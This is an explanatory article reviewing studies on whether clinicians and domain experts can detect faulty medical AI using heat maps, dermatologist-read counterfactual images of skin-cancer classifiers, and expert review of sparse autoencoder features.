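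In an earlier experiment on the effect of a warning, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed classifier was reliable enough to use. Some classifiers relied on a signal planted in the pictures, and the researchers told one group about the possible signals. Even in that group, people who saw heat maps gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 3 out of 5, neither recommending nor rejecting them. Only people who saw a different kind of explanation, which scores how much named concepts matter to the classifier, rejected the faulty ones. The participants were not experts on dogs, and about half had trained a machine-learning model. Still, the result suggests that warning clinicians about bias would not be enough for them to detect it with heat maps.

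The way Grad-CAM works supports the objection to images. Its maps show where the network responded but not why. On a chest X-ray the ribs lie in front of the lungs, so a clinician who sees colour over bone might reasonably assume that the model has found pneumonia behind it. The COPD bias would be even harder to recognise, because the filter was applied to the X-ray and a map can only show locations. Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps also failed to reliably reveal a planted background blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

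Seeing one patient at a time probably contributed too, although Healthcare Dive does not list it among the reasons. Each clinician saw only three patients with biased predictions. A high pneumonia score for one 84-year-old is unremarkable, because many people of that age have pneumonia. The pattern appears only when comparing many patients above and below 80. An additive model's age curve would show it as a single large jump.

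### Ordinary mistakes are harder to see

The planted biases produced maps that pointed to the wrong part of the image. Most wrong predictions do not give themselves away like that. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They measured how far each map concentrated on the chest:

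enrichment = share of the heat inside the chest region / share of the image that region covers

A map spread evenly over the picture scores 1. For the more conventional of the two networks, the median score was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong findings.

The researchers then used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well enrichment separated that network's correct findings from its false alarms.

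| Test site | Enrichment | Model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Adding enrichment to a warning system based on the model's confidence gave no useful improvement anywhere, and in Hanoi it made the system worse.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Many image networks calculate a score by averaging each grid over the whole picture, multiplying by a weight and adding up the results. For these networks,

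score = constant + average heat over all positions

before negative values are removed. The map therefore takes the number the clinician has already seen and spreads it over the picture, so it is not independent evidence that the number is right.

Enrichment is a crude measure, because a radiologist can also check whether the map marks the right part of the chest. But the maps were often wrong about location too. On findings that radiologists had also located, the brightest point fell in the right place 57.5% of the time for one network and 38.1% for the other, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. A correct prediction can come with a misplaced map, so a clinician who rejected every prediction with an odd-looking map would reject many correct ones.

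### Would training or better explanations help?

Several later studies are relevant to the argument that clinicians need more training or clearer explanations, but none repeated the JAMA study to compare trained clinicians with untrained ones.

The closest test of whether training helps used text instead of images. The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three patients. That group scored 14.0 points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group with error-free advice (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). We can't tell from this trial whether the course helped, because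 there was no untrained group, but it did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice.

Experience with AI seems to protect clinicians only modestly against wrong predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians a similar task without heat maps. Wrong predictions lowered treatment accuracy by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 12 points among those who had not. The experienced group also included more physicians and more older people, so even this small difference may have another cause.

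That study mainly aimed to test what happens when the system hides its wrong predictions and tells clinicians to decide for themselves. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so they could hide every wrong prediction, which no real system could do.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
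| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the unnecessary treatment but not the missed treatment. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the disease. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training could correct this, but they did not test whether it would.

Warnings about specific cases are better supported by evidence. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training received ChatGPT's advice on six patients, with errors planted in the advice for three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The added information helped them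 decide when to doubt the advice, though it didn't explain how ChatGPT had reached it. It would not help with a fault that all the language models share.

Clearer explanation formats are not necessarily safer. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, surveyed 33 physicians, who preferred a box drawn around the abnormality with a written report. Across all the formats tested, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses. Another alternative to heat maps is to show pairs of images that differ only in what changes the model's answer, which shows more directly why the model gave that answer.

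### Planting a fault as a test

A clinician could correctly name the brightest area on every heat map, and so get full marks on comprehension questions, but still follow the biased model. When researchers plant the fault themselves, they know the right answer in advance and can measure whether people are misled.

Few studies show clinicians heat maps from a deliberately biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 33 of 51 studies explicitly measured clinicians' understanding, and 25 of those reported a benefit. Only six explicitly measured whether explanations protected clinicians from incorrect AI. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, and the other two had mixed or null results.

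The test works only if the model has learned the planted fault. Adebayo and colleagues checked this by adding the signal to ordinary images and counting how many of the model's predictions switched to the class the signal was supposed to indicate. They called a model faulty if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did. Without this check, reviewers might approve a model that had ignored the signal, and the researchers would wrongly count the approval as a failure to spot the fault.

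Researchers also need to test normal models to measure false alarms. When Adebayo and colleagues put a hospital tag on images, heat maps often highlighted it even for models that did not use it. Reviewers who rejected every model with a highlighted tag would therefore reject many sound models along with the faulty ones. Testing both kinds of model gives the detection and false-alarm rates needed to work out how strongly a flag indicates that a model is faulty.

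Researchers can also introduce the fault into the explanation and leave the model unchanged. A 2026 study of insulin dosing, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, did this in ten cases by shuffling the contributions among the inputs. This tests whether doctors read the explanation critically, but it cannot test whether an accurate explanation would help them catch a bad model.

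The JAMA study measured only indirectly whether clinicians detected the bias. Its registered outcomes were diagnoses and treatments, and none covered whether clinicians thought the model was faulty. Some may have noticed something odd but still let a high score influence them. They were also diagnosing patients, not inspecting a model. A radiologist given 50 maps and told to look for bias might do much better, but the study provides no evidence either way.

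Developers could have found the age bias without heat maps by comparing false alarms in patients above and below 80. This comparison works when the recorded diagnoses are right. Jenna Wiens, who also worked on the study, gives the example of doctors underdiagnosing heart failure in women. A model trained on their records could learn that women are at lower risk, and its mistakes would look correct when tested against the same records. Somebody who knows that the diagnoses are unreliable would have to point this out.

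## Dermatologists describing what skin-cancer classifiers respond to

Heat maps are especially uninformative for skin cancer because a mole's colours, texture and pigment pattern all occupy the same place. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, tried three kinds of heat map on pictures of moles and learned only that a classifier might be responding to the mole. They turned to counterfactual images, which are copies of a picture altered to change a classifier's answer. Two dermatologists compared the copies and wrote down what differed.

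The audit covered five classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier whose developers compared its performance to that of dermatologists
- ModelDerm, an academic classifier from 2018, a later version of which has European approval
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), two smartphone apps for the public
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller copy of the classifier that won a 2020 melanoma competition

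The pictures showed either melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, or harmless growths that resemble it. One set held 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The other held 889 ordinary photographs. The researchers also tested the accuracy of the five classifiers on 282 photographs that were not used to train any of them, and all five did poorly.

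### Making a benign and a malignant version

For each classifier and each set of pictures, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative model, a neural network that produces images. It receives a real picture and a target score, and training adjusts it to minimise

realism penalty + 3 × error in reconstructing the original + gap between the classifier's score and the target

The classifier stays fixed throughout. The realism penalty comes from a second network trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The reconstruction term requires the generator to turn the altered picture back into the original, so it can't just swap in a different mole. An earlier version of the method gave this term a weight of 100, but the alterations became easy to see only after the researchers lowered it to 3.

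The generator then made two versions of each picture, one with a target score of 0.05 (benign) and one with 0.95 (malignant). In one example, Scanoma scored the original at 0.82, the benign version at 0.08 and the malignant version at 0.94, with anything above 0.50 counting as malignant. The two versions differed in the colour of the mole and the brown spots on the skin around it. Comparing the two versions is safer than comparing either with the original, because any blur or tint the generator adds to every image it makes will appear in both.

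A generator can also change things that the classifier ignores. To test for this, the researchers trained a classifier on pictures without red dots, then trained generators on pictures in which every melanoma had a red dot in the corner. The older version of the method altered the dot, which would have misled anyone reading the pairs. The researchers' revised version left the dot unchanged.

### What the dermatologists did, and how long it took

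The researchers kept an original image only if it gave usable pairs for all five classifiers. Both versions in a pair had to fall on the correct side of the threshold, and both dermatologists had to judge them free of visible flaws. The audit used 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs that met these criteria, giving 960 pairs (192 × 5).

The two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, worked separately. The software shuffled the pairs from different classifiers together and put the malignant version on the left or right at random. For each pair, the dermatologists answered two questions:

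1. Which picture is more likely to show a melanoma?
2. What differs between the pictures, and in which one is it more marked?

For the first 100 pairs they described the differences in their own words. The team grouped these descriptions into a menu, so that "more skin lines" and "skin lines more prominent" became one entry, and the dermatologists used the menu for the remaining pairs. They could still type in anything new. The researchers then calculated

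frequency = readings that note the attribute in one direction / all readings

and said that an attribute leaned towards malignant if readers had noted it in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one, or the reverse for benign.

| Step | Amount of work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Training the generators | 10 generative models | One week to one month each on one graphics card |
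| Screening for flaws | At least 1,920 images per dermatologist | Not reported |
| Describing the differences | 960 pairs per dermatologist | About 24 hours each |

The 24-hour figure is based on the reported pace of about 30 minutes for 20 pairs, or 90 seconds per pair. Together the dermatologists spent about 48 hours describing pairs, or just under 10 person-hours per classifier. Experts would need about as long to review a whole additive model with 68 functions, but here that time covered only one classifier's behaviour on 192 pictures. The screening figure is a minimum because it excludes the images that the dermatologists rejected.

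According to the paper, two of its co-authors, Cai and Daneshjou, analyzed the images. As in the heart study, the blinding was useful, but the reviewers were not independent.

### Darker moles, pinker pictures

The dermatologists noted darker pigmentation of the mole in most pairs, and it was the most frequent difference for every classifier and both kinds of picture.

| What differed | Effect on the classifiers | Medical standing |
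|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | Towards malignant for all five, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the mole | Usually towards malignant, all five | Accepted sign |
| Irregular pigment network | Towards malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign |
| Blue-white veil over the mole | Towards malignant, mostly SIIM-ISIC | Accepted sign |
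| More textured surrounding skin | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | Not an established sign |
| Hair | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on photographs | Not an established sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Varied by classifier | Not in diagnostic guidelines |
| Pinker picture | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards malignant for Scanoma | Probably lighting or camera settings |
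| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant on photographs, most often for SIIM-ISIC | Not an established sign |

ModelDerm was never trained on dermoscopic images, which may explain its odd behaviour on them. It classified one melanoma as benign but scored a version with a lighter mole as malignant, the opposite of what a dermatologist would expect.

Some of the classifiers' mistakes were reasonable. Scanoma classified one harmless mole as malignant partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team would have biopsied it for the same reasons. In another harmless case, Scanoma's prediction depended partly on the surrounding skin having too little texture, which no dermatologist would accept as a reason.

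The classifiers' clearest fault is that they respond to pinkness. In the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), DeGrave says pinkness may come from a picture's lighting or colour balance. Someone who photographed the same mole under two lamps could therefore get different results from an app.

Darker surrounding skin is a more worrying difference and harder to interpret. It might mean that a classifier gives higher scores to people with dark skin, or only that it gives higher scores to dim photographs. Dermatologists noted this difference most often for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on light skin. The researchers tried to separate the two explanations by changing the brightness of the photographs in three ways, but the results depended on the method.

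Dermatologists can name an attribute without knowing why a classifier learned it. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Daneshjou suggests that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin, which would lead a classifier to associate hair with cancer. On dermoscopic images, however, the audit mostly found more hair in the benign versions. Determining why a classifier learned either association would require examining its training data.

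An attribute that looks irrelevant may also turn out to be useful. The 2023 paper lists brown spots among the attributes of debatable relevance. DeGrave (2024), in the dissertation *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, adds that a later study found sun damage more often around melanomas than around harmless moles. A developer who had trained a classifier to ignore brown spots might have made it miss a real sign of melanoma.

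### How far the dermatologists agreed

The researchers used Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance, to compare each dermatologist's answer to the first question with each classifier's. The malignant version was on the left about half the time, so a dermatologist who always chose the left picture, or guessed, would match the classifier on 50% of pairs. With chance agreement at 0.5, the formula reduces to

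κ = 2 × share of pairs on which they agree − 1

A dermatologist who agreed with a classifier on 80% of pairs would have a kappa of 0.6, and one who agreed on 40% would have −0.2. A negative value means the dermatologist usually chose the picture the classifier had scored as benign.

The paper plots the kappas but doesn't give their values. Dermatologists and classifiers generally agreed, but ModelDerm had negative kappas on dermoscopic images and low kappas on photographs. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists on both kinds of image, but other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with experts is a poor guide to accuracy. The agreement may partly reflect how obvious the alterations were, since anyone who always picked the darker mole would have agreed with most of the classifiers most of the time.

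There is no kappa for agreement between the two dermatologists. DeGrave compared their lists and found that they usually agreed on which attributes mattered and in which direction, but not on how often each one appeared. Small differences in frequency between classifiers therefore mean little. Naming the attributes is also partly a matter of choice. For one of Scanoma's mistakes, the 2023 paper describes the missing skin texture as "skin grooves or reticulation", while the dissertation mentions only reticulation, a net-like pattern.

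### From a list of differences to a claim about the classifier

The audit assumes that the classifier responds to whatever differs between the two versions. The best support for this assumption comes from a test that used neither the generators nor the dermatologists. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded how each classifier's score changed. Pinker images lowered DeepDerm's scores and raised Scanoma's, as expected from the dermatologists' lists. Software can change colour precisely, but no existing tool could reliably add an irregular pigment network without altering something else, so most of the other attributes have not been confirmed in this way.

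The same test shows that how often dermatologists note an attribute is not a measure of how strongly it affects a classifier. They noted a pinker background most often for SIIM-ISIC, in 42% of pairs, but DeepDerm responded most to a colour shift, with its average score falling by 0.17. The strongest influences on a classifier could even be among the least reported. If a classifier is extremely sensitive to an attribute, the generator needs to change it only slightly to reverse the answer, and a dermatologist is then less likely to notice the change.

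The generator may also favour some changes over others. DeGrave notes that similar generators handle large changes of shape poorly, so this one may rarely have altered the size of a mole even if size mattered to the classifier. Retraining a generator produced the same main differences in example pictures, so chance is an unlikely cause, but retraining would not reveal a bias that all the generators share.

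In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) object to using a generator to explain a classifier, because that explains one black box with another. Their own method uses no generator. It starts with a picture classified as healthy and finds a similar one classified as diseased. It then shifts the pixels in a small patch of the healthy picture towards values that were important in the diseased one, until the classification changes. The origin of every change is known, but the result may not look like a real disease. A dermatologist might see only an odd patch and have no name for it, so this method could be harder for experts to use even though it describes the classifier more directly.

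The dermatologists' method cannot show whether two attributes matter only in combination, and it reveals little about things that rarely appear in the pictures, such as stitches. The dermatologists may also overlook patterns that have no name in dermatology. They did not review pairs from any classifier whose workings were already known, so the study cannot show how often their lists are right.

### Testing an audit on classifiers with known answers

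Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals and matched positive controls*. Their audit runs automatically, without dermatologists. Its generator has seven settings, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma. The audit raises one setting from 0 to 1, holds the other six fixed, and measures the change in the classifier's log-odds of melanoma.

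Earlier researchers had tested explanations by adding artificial marks to pictures. Rahman and colleagues instead trained classifiers to detect only one feature from the checklist. These classifiers served as positive controls, because a working audit should find that feature.

In the first attempt, the researchers trained one control to separate pictures with the most irregular pigmentation from those with the least, and another to do the same for the blue-white veil. They ran the audit from four starting points. It identified pigmentation from all four but the veil from none, so it failed the rule they had set in advance.

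The veil control was faulty. Only 41 of 33,126 pictures had a veil score of 0.5 or more, so the "high" and "low" groups barely differed in veil (0.33 standard deviations). They differed much more in visible blood vessels (1.22), and the control had apparently learned to detect those, so the audit was probably correct in reporting a strong response to blood vessels.

In the second attempt, the researchers paired each picture that scored high on a feature with one that scored low on it but had the same diagnosis and similar scores on the other six features. They trained four controls for each feature.

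| Feature | Controls identified | Controls identified with a second set of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Blood vessels | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Pigmentation | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Regression (faded areas of a mole) | 4 of 4 | Too few pictures to test |

One model had labelled the pictures for both the generator and the first controls, so the two might have shared its mistakes. The second set of labels therefore came from a separately trained model, although both models had learned from the same expert-labelled pictures. An alternative method, TCAV, which scores how much named concepts matter to a classifier, identified only 11 of the 16 controls in the first set.

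These good results cover four of the seven features. The researchers built matched controls only for features that rose more under their own setting than under any other, which excluded veil, streaks and dots. Even the settings that worked also changed other features. For example, the pigmentation setting increased measured veil more than measured pigmentation.

Side effects also hid a real response to blood vessels in Rahman and colleagues' audit of six melanoma classifiers. Raising the blood-vessel setting increased the log-odds by only 0.29 on average, which alone would suggest that the classifiers nearly ignored blood vessels. A further analysis found that the change in blood vessels had added between 0.40 and 1.25, but unintended changes to other features had cancelled part of that increase.

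The researchers also audited 18 classifiers trained on randomly shuffled diagnoses, which could not have learned anything about melanoma. The audit still found a significant positive response in 13% of its checks on these classifiers, and four of the 18 would have passed as pigmentation controls. Some of these responses may have been genuine, since a classifier can respond to dark pictures without having learned how darkness relates to diagnosis.

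The most reassuring result of the dermatologists' audit, that darker pigmentation topped all five lists, is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Of the 18 shuffled classifiers, which had learned nothing about melanoma, 11 also responded to pigmentation more than to any other feature. In the 2026 study, the real melanoma classifiers stood out because they responded about four times as strongly as the shuffled ones did on average, but the dermatologists' frequencies do not measure strength.

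The 2026 results still support both main findings from 2023. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the log-odds of melanoma in all 15 classifiers trained on one dataset, by an average of 3.12 (multiplying the odds by about 23), and in all six classifiers trained on another. Changing only the colour of a picture also changed the classifiers' predictions.

Dermatologists who could type in anything they noticed discovered that hair and skin texture mattered, which an automatic audit with seven fixed features could not have done. Rahman and colleagues recommend adding a dermatologist's reading to their own method. The reverse would also be useful: researchers could mix pairs from matched controls and shuffled classifiers into a dermatologist's review, then count how often the dermatologist named the right feature and how often they named "darker pigmentation" for a classifier that had learned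 nothing. At 90 seconds per pair, 20 pairs from each of three such classifiers would add an hour and a half to the review.

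## Medical experts checking features found inside neural networks

The dermatologists worked out what the classifiers respond to by comparing pictures that changed the classifiers' answers. Researchers can also split a network's internal activity into separate features and name each one for an expert to check. This resembles reviewing an additive model one curve at a time, but a second network has to find the features first, and it usually finds thousands.

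### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A neural network represents each input internally as long lists of numbers. Experts can't interpret these numbers one by one, because each usually helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites one of these lists as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. Each position in the longer list is a feature, and the number at that position shows how active the feature is.

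The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original list from the active features:

rebuilt list = constant + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here h₁ is the activity of feature 1, which is never negative, and d₁ is a fixed list of numbers that the feature contributes. Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSE*, train their autoencoder to minimise the standard loss:

loss = ‖rebuilt list − original list‖² + λ × (h₁ + h₂ + …)

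The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is small when the features preserve the information in the original list. The second is a penalty on activity. Like the lasso in RuleFit, it pushes most entries to zero, and λ sets its strength. Suppose the autoencoder could describe a passage about kidney stones in two ways, with invented numbers:

| Description | Squared error | Total activity | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 0.5 |
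|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two active features | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Six active features | 0.02 | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

Strengthening the penalty changes which description has the lower loss, from the more accurate one to the shorter one. Instead of using a penalty, other autoencoders keep a fixed number of the most active features for each input and set the rest to zero.

The features have no names after training. To name one, researchers have to find the examples that activate it most and work out what they share. Because there are so many features, they usually use a language model for this.

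### Five clinicians predict when a feature activates

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, applied sparse autoencoders to medical search at Doctolib, a French healthcare software company. The search system converts each question and each passage in its collection into a list of numbers, then ranks the passages by how closely their lists match the question's. In the version the researchers analysed most closely, each list had 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder converted each list into 3,072 features, of which at most 64 were active. During training, an extra term in the loss pushed each question's features closer to those of passages that answer it.

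A small medical language model gave each feature a topic, a short description and some keywords. Its input was the five passages and five questions that activated the feature most, plus two passages that did not activate it. Feature 2177, for example, got the topic "bone" and a description that mentions bone tissue, bone cells and regeneration.

The researchers tested these names by activation prediction, in which a reader sees a feature's description and a passage and predicts whether the passage activates the feature. Five clinicians did this for 30 features, with one passage per feature. Half of the passages activated their feature. The clinicians answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 4 (definitely yes).

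The average of their five answers correlated at 0.81 with the features' actual behaviour and had an AUC of 0.92. It classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. In all three errors, the clinicians expected the feature to be inactive, but it was active. With only 30 passages, the 95% interval for this accuracy runs from about 73% to 98%. Bouchacourt and Brison do not report individual scores, agreement between the clinicians or the time they took.

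The 30 features were a random half of the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, which came from running the same test with a language model in place of the clinicians. The researchers could score 2,379 features, so the clinicians saw only features from the top 2.5%, whose descriptions had already worked when the language model used them. Across all the scored features, the language model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 and an average AUC of 0.74.

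Some of that gap may exist because clinicians read medical text better than a small language model does, or because averaging five answers cancels individual mistakes. The two sets of figures also come from different calculations. The researchers could have separated these causes by giving the clinicians a second set of 30 features, chosen at random from all 2,379.

The clinicians' result is still useful because the automatic score is noisy. The score used at most three passages that activated a feature and three that did not. A worthless description would rank all three activating passages first by chance one time in 20, so this could happen for more than 100 of the 2,379 features. If the clinicians saw passages that were not used for scoring, their success suggests that most descriptions in the top group did not score well by chance.

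### A good label does not make a pattern sound

Activation prediction tests whether a label describes when a feature is active, but not what the model does with the feature. If a pneumonia model had an "asthma" feature that wrongly lowered its estimate of risk, clinicians could predict the feature's activity perfectly by looking for asthma in the notes without learning that it affected the estimate this way.

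The search system made this kind of mistake when asked which laboratory tests newborns need while taking oral retinoids (drugs related to vitamin A), and how often. An irrelevant passage about acne patients ranked fourth because it strongly activated features labelled "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance". A passage with the answer, liver and blood-fat tests every three months, ranked 23rd. It activated the "infant health" feature but didn't contain the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". All four labels look reasonable, so a clinician could have approved them all without noticing that the system gave the patient's age too little weight.

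Bouchacourt and Brison found this error by comparing the features' activity in the two passages. Experts could do the same, but they would then be reviewing search results and need to know which passages were relevant.

### Names that cover only part of what activates a feature

A label can also be wrong in ways that its best examples do not reveal. For a question about preventing abdominal aortic aneurysms, the system ranked a passage about preventing Alzheimer's disease second. The passage has nothing to do with blood clots, yet it activated a feature labelled "venous thromboembolism prevention". The feature apparently responds to prevention more generally, so an expert who trusted the label would have predicted that the passage would not activate it.

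A feature's name describes weak activity less well than strong activity, because the name is based on the passages where the feature is most active. The language model gave an average probability of 0.45 that a feature would be active when it was among the five most active for a passage, and 0.21 when it ranked between 16th and 20th. The main test counted a feature as active only if it was among the passage's top 20, although up to 64 features could be active at once.

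The opposite problem is a feature that stays inactive on text that fits its name. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write ten new texts for each feature, similar to the examples that activated it most strongly. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

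To check whether the new texts had failed to activate features because they were poor matches for the features' examples, the researchers asked people to rate 102 texts without telling them where the texts came from. The raters judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from that feature's examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples. They rated all 16 control texts, which were written for other features, as weakly related or unrelated.

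Rarely active features seem to have this problem most. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked whether the same features stayed active in GPT-2, an early language model. Rare features stayed active about 65% of the time when the autoencoder allowed 32 active features per input, but only 50% when it allowed 128. Common features nearly always stayed active. A feature for an uncommon disease could easily be unreliable, even if its best examples look perfect.

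The Doctolib clinicians' perfect record on the 15 inactive passages is less impressive than it sounds, because an inactive passage from a collection covering ten medical disciplines will usually be about an unrelated topic. Passages that fit a feature's name but leave the feature inactive would have been a much harder test.

### Faults that appear only when two features are side by side

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a program for finding bad features and bad explanations. They tested it with three people they call domain experts, but whose field is interpretability research. Two were PhD students and one was a researcher with a master's degree, and they had one to three years' experience. The participants examined general text features from Google's Gemma 2 language model, so the study shows how interpretability specialists can sort features but doesn't show whether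 doctors can.

The autoencoder had 16,384 features. For each one, the program showed examples that activated it, explanations from three language models and scores for those explanations. After a 30-minute tutorial, each expert worked through three stages:

1. Compare pairs of similar features and flag any that divide one concept arbitrarily.
2. Decide whether the explanations of a single feature match its examples.
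3. If they do not, decide whether the explanations missed a pattern in the wording, missed a pattern in the context, or had no pattern to find.

In the first stage, one expert compared a feature that responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", with another that responded to "state". The first feature apparently did not respond to the common word "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's explanation was accurate, so reading either one alone would not have revealed the gap. In medicine, a "kidney disease" feature might stay inactive for kidney stones because another feature responds to them instead.

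Reviewers could not check every pair, since 16,384 features form about 134 million pairs. The program therefore suggested pairs of features that make similar contributions to the rebuilt list, so reviewers could miss related features whose contributions looked different.

The three experts each spent 112 to 132 minutes labelling and gave final categories to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand. A classifier trained on each expert's labels then categorised the rest. Kim and colleagues compared both the experts' and the classifiers' labels with those that one of them had assigned to 233 features after consulting a language model's suggestions. F1, averaged over the five categories, was 0.60 to 0.65 for the experts' labels and 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifiers'. The program had selected features for the experts partly because they were difficult, so the classifiers may do better on ordinary ones.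 Even so, this small number of expert judgements was a poor basis for labelling thousands of features.

The experts and their classifiers were much better than automatic scores at recognising features with no coherent pattern, catching 67% to 87% of them. A method that used only the scores caught 10% and rated 58% of them well explained. In the experts' final totals, which came mostly from the classifiers, 43% to 46% of all features had no coherent pattern, so a doctor would have nothing meaningful to approve in them.

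Agreement between the experts ranged from a kappa of 0.48 to 0.66. They differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained rather than incoherent. One expert read the machine-written explanations before the examples and later reversed three decisions. For a feature explained as "missing", this expert found few matches at first, then noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" fitted. The other two formed their own view first and did not have this problem. This weakly supports asking reviewers for their own view before showing them the explanation.

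### Features named from pathologists' drawings

In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) started from medical concepts and looked for features that matched them. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by how its glands are arranged, with patterns numbered from 3 to 5 in order of severity. For an existing dataset, three pathologists had separately outlined structures such as sieve-like cribriform glands on each tissue sample.

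The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features on the internal activity of an image network. They adjusted it so that small groups of features predicted where the pathologists had drawn each structure. This named 69 features in six groups. A separate grading network used all 2,048 features.

The pathologists supplied the outlines, and the researchers measured how well each group's activity matched them, but no pathologist reviewed the features themselves. On samples outlined by pathologists whose work the autoencoder was not trained on, the AUC was 0.90 for cribriform glands but only 0.72 for comedonecrosis, areas of dead cells inside a tumour.

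The names of individual features are less reliable than the names of groups. Of the 24 features in the cribriform group, 20 were most strongly associated with cribriform glands, but only 3 of 12 in the solid tumour group and 1 of 5 in the comedonecrosis group were most strongly associated with the structure they were named after. These structures often occur together, so a pathologist might see several of them in a feature's strongest examples.

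In addition to activation prediction, the study tested whether the grading network used the features. The researchers set all named features for a pattern to zero and counted how many areas of tissue the network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they did the same with 20 random sets of unnamed features, each the same size as the named set and active about as often.

| Pattern | Features removed | Change after removing named features | Change after removing random sets |
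|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The network relies on the named features. Pathologists use cribriform glands to recognise pattern 4, so if that group's name is right, relying on it is medically sound. But the network still made nearly half of its pattern 4 decisions after the removal. Zafeiriou and colleagues expected this, because pattern 4 is broad and one of its structures had too few outlines to get its own group. The remaining evidence could also include shortcuts, which a pathologist who checked only the 69 named features would miss.

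The Witte study shows that such shortcuts can exist. Its autoencoder found features in prostate images that helped identify which scanner had produced the images, and some of these features responded to empty background.

Pathologists could review the 69 features blind. For each feature, they would see the tissue that activates it most, but not its name, and say what the tissue shows and which pattern the feature should support. The researchers could then compare these answers with the names and with the effects of removing each feature. At the DECODE experts' pace of about 80 seconds per completed feature, this would take each pathologist about an hour and a half.

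### Training the autoencoder again changes the features

Retraining the autoencoder can replace many of the features that experts have reviewed, even though the model itself has not changed.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data, changing only the random numbers they started from. For a small language model, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For the larger Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30%. Some features that appeared in only one run had accurate explanations, so an expert could approve a sensible feature that the next run would not contain.

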